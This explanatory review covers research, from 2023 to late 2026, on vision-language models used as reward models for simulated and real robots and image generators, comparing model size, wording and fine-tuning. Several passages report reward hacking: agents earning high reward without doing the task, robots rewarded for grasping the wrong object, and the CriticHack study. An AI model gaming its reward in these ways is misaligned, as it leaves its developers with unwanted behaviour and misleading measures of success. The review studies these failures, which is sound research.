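Two months after Rocamonde and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team reported a similar trend in a different environment. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used CLIP models to train agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent has to find, lift or move objects named in a sentence. The simulator records whether the agent achieved the goal, so the researchers could check the results without a human rater.

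Their reward differs from plain cosine similarity. They compare the image with the goal sentence and with sentences for other possible goals, then turn the similarities into a probability:

p = exp(similarity to the goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity to each sentence / τ)

Here τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p is above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when the reward is 1.

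Baumli and colleagues first tested the reward models on a fixed set of recordings. They measured precision, the share of rewards given when the agent had achieved the goal, and recall, the share of achievements that earned a reward. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so they compared the models' full precision-recall curves. The curves improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team then trained agents on the different rewards, agents with more accurate reward models earned more of the simulator's true reward on tasks held out from training.

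This is good independent support for the idea that larger models give better rewards, and it removes the doubts about a single human rater. But it does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also used two different kinds of image encoder. Baumli and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect. In a separate set of tasks on a simulated Android device, descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than instructions to open an app. Rocamonde and colleagues used the same kneeling sentence for all four models, and a smaller model might have done better with a different sentence.

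The Playhouse agents improved over a range of model sizes in which the kneeling robot's success rate was mostly 0%. The two results are compatible because Baumli and colleagues trained their agents on many goals, and an average over many goals can rise gradually even if the agent learns each one suddenly, at a different model size.

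## What the authors expected of future models, and what later tests found

Rocamonde and colleagues concluded that future VLMs would be useful reward models for a wider range of tasks. Their argument has four parts:

1. Rewards get better as models get larger.
2. The failures in their experiments came from the limits of current models, such as weak spatial reasoning.
3. Those limits will mostly disappear in larger and more capable models.
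4. Large models are robust, meaning that an agent cannot easily earn high rewards from them without doing the task.

The comparison of four CLIP models supports the claim about model size, at least for the kneeling task. The claim about future models was a forecast, and researchers can now check it against three years of newer models. The evidence for the claims about failures and robustness, which concern the 2023 experiments, is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

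### Did the failures come from CLIP?

CLIP struggled with unrealistic images. Besides CartPole, the team tested MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the original, plain graphics, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but gave poor guidance elsewhere, and the team could not train an agent to do the task. After they added textures to the mountain and the car, agents succeeded every time at most strengths of goal-baseline regularization.

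Realistic colours and a better camera position raised the humanoid's kneeling success from 36% to 100%. The robot's body and the task prompt stayed the same, so the change in images probably explains the improvement. Few of the internet pictures that CLIP learned from look like bare simulator graphics.

However, the team solved this problem by changing the colours and the camera rather than the model. A more capable model might have worked with the original colours, but they don't report trying one. The original camera moved with the robot, which could hide the robot's pose and make some tasks impossible for any model to judge.

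Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that two of the three failed tasks, hands on hips and crossed arms, failed because the images look so similar to ordinary standing that CLIP could not distinguish them. They suggest that the third, standing on one leg, may be physically impossible in the simulator because the robot has round feet. In that case CLIP would not be the cause, yet the paper's abstract links every failure to known limits of VLMs.

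When the researchers announced the work, they added that the robot could briefly cross its arms or stand on one leg, but not competently. The main difficulty may therefore have been holding the pose, possibly because of the reward, the training or the robot's body.

Two simple checks would have helped show whether CLIP caused the failures. For crossed arms, the team could have set the robot's joints by hand and compared CLIP's score for that image with its score for ordinary standing. If standing scored as high or higher, CLIP's scoring was the problem. For standing on one leg, they could have trained an agent on a reward computed from the simulator's record of which feet touch the floor. If that agent also kept falling over, a better VLM would probably not have helped.

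### Reward hacking and the authors' caveats

The researchers said they found little evidence of reward hacking, which means earning high reward without performing the intended task. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, they saw some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, but it disappeared with larger models. They gave no numbers and did not describe the behaviour, so this is weak evidence that large models are robust to reward hacking.

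The experiments also used the same algorithm and length of training for every humanoid task, so they did not test the effect of stronger optimisation. With a better algorithm or more training, an agent might find poses that CLIP overrates and that these agents missed. Rocamonde and colleagues leave this question to future work, although in their abstract they describe VLM-RMs as "remarkably robust" when the VLM is large enough.

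The answer also depends on how reward hacking is defined. If CLIP scores ordinary standing about as high as standing with crossed arms, an agent that just stands earns a high reward without doing the task. This fits the definition of reward hacking, but the authors classify it as a limit of CLIP's abilities.

Rocamonde and colleagues accept that some problems will outlast current models. A short sentence may leave out part of what the user wants, and they expect this risk to grow with more complex tasks. In their kneeling task, for example, the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" does not specify how many knees, but the human rater required both on the floor. A model that understood the sentence perfectly could reward a robot on one knee, and the rater would fail it.

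For complex tasks, the authors suggest using a VLM that can discuss the task with the user. They also consider it crucial to monitor trained agents independently of the automated reward. They see their scheme as a toy model of approaches in which one pretrained model oversees another, and they do not propose using it alone to align powerful AI systems.

### Judging a sequence of actions

David Lindner, who led the humanoid project, later helped test whether VLMs could judge a series of actions instead of a single image. For *ViSTa Dataset*, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) collected more than 4,000 videos from a simulated home, the game Minecraft and the real world, each showing between one and eight actions. A model had to pick the description that matched each video. Some problems used the same actions in different sequences to test order alone.

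On those problems, CLIP did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers averaged CLIP's vectors for 32 frames, which discards the frames' order, so any CLIP model used this way would fail, however large. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received 16 frames and described them before scoring each description. It did clearly better, but its score began to fall beyond four actions and had roughly halved by eight.

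Size did seem to help on problems a model could solve without knowing the order of the frames. CLIP did much better than ViCLIP, a smaller model built for video, when each received eight frames. Wybitul and colleagues also found that models judged real videos better than similar simulated ones, which fits the results with more realistic textures.

### Size against training

By 2026, most of this research used generative VLMs, which take a written prompt with images or video and answer in words. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) compared 22 of them on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model received a task and a video and rated the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A model's error is the average distance between its ratings and the correct ones, which a person had checked.

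| Model | Mean error, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned) | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B (Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned) | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 |

Doubling the size of Qwen3-VL from four billion parameters (4B) to eight billion (8B) lowered the error by 0.14. Fine-tuning on about 45,000 rated examples lowered it more, by 0.19 for the 4B model and 0.23 for the 8B model. GPT-5 mini also beat the larger GPT-5, so a bigger model from the same company was not always a better judge.

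The fine-tuned models had an advantage because many test examples were made the same way as their training data, by cutting videos of successful attempts short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. A fairer comparison uses the 1,000 test videos from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials in which people had rated both successes and natural failures. On those videos, fine-tuning the 8B model lowered its error only from 0.847 to 0.768. Even without fine-tuning, the 8B model had a lower error than GPT-5 mini (0.862), GPT-5 (1.028) and Gemini 3 Pro (1.234).

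A second robotics study also suggests that training matters. In July 2026, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues reported in *ROBOMETER* how well reward models rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the correct order. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47, so the larger model had no advantage.

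Their own model, Robometer, also has a 4B VLM at its core, and its score depended heavily on what it learned from:

- 0.31 when it learned only to estimate progress in successful attempts
- 0.54 when it also learned to say which of two videos was better
- 0.64 when the training data also included failed attempts

General pretraining still seems essential. A 500-million-parameter model that did not start from a pretrained VLM scored only 0.01 after training on the same robot data, although its smaller size may explain part of the difference.

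The clearest result in favour of size comes from image generation. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, trained an image generator to follow its prompts more closely, with an unmodified VLM as the source of reward. They showed the VLM each generated image and measured how strongly it predicted the original prompt as a description:

reward = average over the prompt's tokens of log p(token | image, earlier tokens)

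In April, Liu and colleagues reported results from training an image generator with rewards from Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Another AI model compared images from the trained generator with images from the original one. The trained generator's win rate was 26.8 percentage points higher than the original's with the 32B reward, and 18.3 points higher with the 8B reward. The 32B reward also gave better results on three of four public measures.

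However, the 32B model had also written the captions used as prompts for training and the image comparison. This probably helped it, since the reward measures how well a model predicts those captions. The public tests used other prompts, so they are better evidence that size itself helped.

How the reward was obtained from the model mattered more than the model's size. When Liu and colleagues asked the same 32B model to write a score for each image, the trained generator did slightly worse than the original (by 3.3 points). The model often gave every image for a prompt the same score, so the generator had nothing to learn from. Cosine similarity avoids that problem because it can reflect small differences between images.

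### The same goal in different words

Rocamonde and colleagues' main results use one sentence per task, so they don't show how much the wording mattered. In September 2026, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of wording in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. They took 2,390 robot videos, mostly kept the 1-to-5 ratings from RoboReward's test set, and wrote 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions. They counted how often a model rated the same video 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another.

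The table shows results for the hardest paraphrases, which turn an instruction to act into a description of the finished state, or the reverse.

| Model family | Contradictory ratings, from smaller to larger model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B, 32B, 235B) | 20%, 26%, 19%, 26% |
| Gemma 3 (12B, 27B) | 21%, 32% |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 56%, 36% |
| RoboReward (4B, 8B) | 9%, 11% |

Jeung and colleagues write that contradictions tend to increase with size in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families. But their numbers for Qwen3-VL go up and down, so the safer conclusion is that size made no consistent difference. Training specifically on robot rewards helped much more.

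These contradictions can matter even when average accuracy is the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a mean error of 0.97 on these paraphrases, but Gemini contradicted itself on 61% of the videos and Claude on 16%. When each model had to choose the best of 20 attempts, Gemini's choice was on average 1.33 points worse than the best available, and Claude's was 0.58 points worse.

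### Newer models with better prompts

The best support for the 2023 forecast came in November 2026, when Memmel, Yin and colleagues reported in *D&A* that general-purpose VLMs tend to assume the robot has succeeded. In April, for example, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that rewarded any change between frames, so the robot would have earned reward just for moving.

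Their solution first has a VLM list the objects in the scene, using the video and the instruction. Without seeing the instruction, the VLM then describes what the robot does, so it cannot simply describe what was supposed to happen. In a separate call, a model reads the description, writes what success would look like, and rates the robot's progress against that standard.

In tests of 28 models from four families, this method gave better rewards with more capable models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it roughly matched the best fine-tuned reward models. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and no training on robot data, it came first on all three benchmarks in the study, including the one from RoboReward, which a fine-tuned 8B model had led in January.

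This is what Rocamonde and colleagues expected of more capable models. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because newer models also differ in their training data and methods. The prompts matter too, because Memmel and colleagues got better results from the same models with their method than by asking directly for a rating.

### What happened when robots trained on these rewards

Most of these scores come from fixed sets of videos, whereas an agent in training can learn behaviour that the reward model overrates. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on fixed videos and the performance of the robot trained with it. But nearly all the reward models in this test were versions of one model at different stages of fine-tuning, so they probably made similar mistakes. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy could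 have very different weaknesses.

They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that could already do each task occasionally.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the first task is unlikely to be chance, but 20 attempts are too few to show whether RoboReward and the human differ on the drawer task.

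However, in the Robometer study, RoboReward 4B often gave full marks when a robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a task of putting a bowl on a table, the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward 4B and to 85% with Robometer. Memmel and colleagues saw a similar error in TOPReward, a method that uses the probability a VLM gives to the word "True". It gave high rewards for picking up either an ice cream cone or a banana, when only one was correct.

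A higher success rate does not rule out this kind of error. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a review by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), cites a study called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed reward model increased both successful attempts and attempts with the wrong object. Liang, Lin and colleagues also tested 27 reward models and found, in results published in November, that the best ones ranked whole attempts well enough to select good examples. Moment-to-moment ratings were less reliable because they tended to rise during an attempt whether or not the robot was getting closer to the goal. None of the 27 models indicated when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the task.
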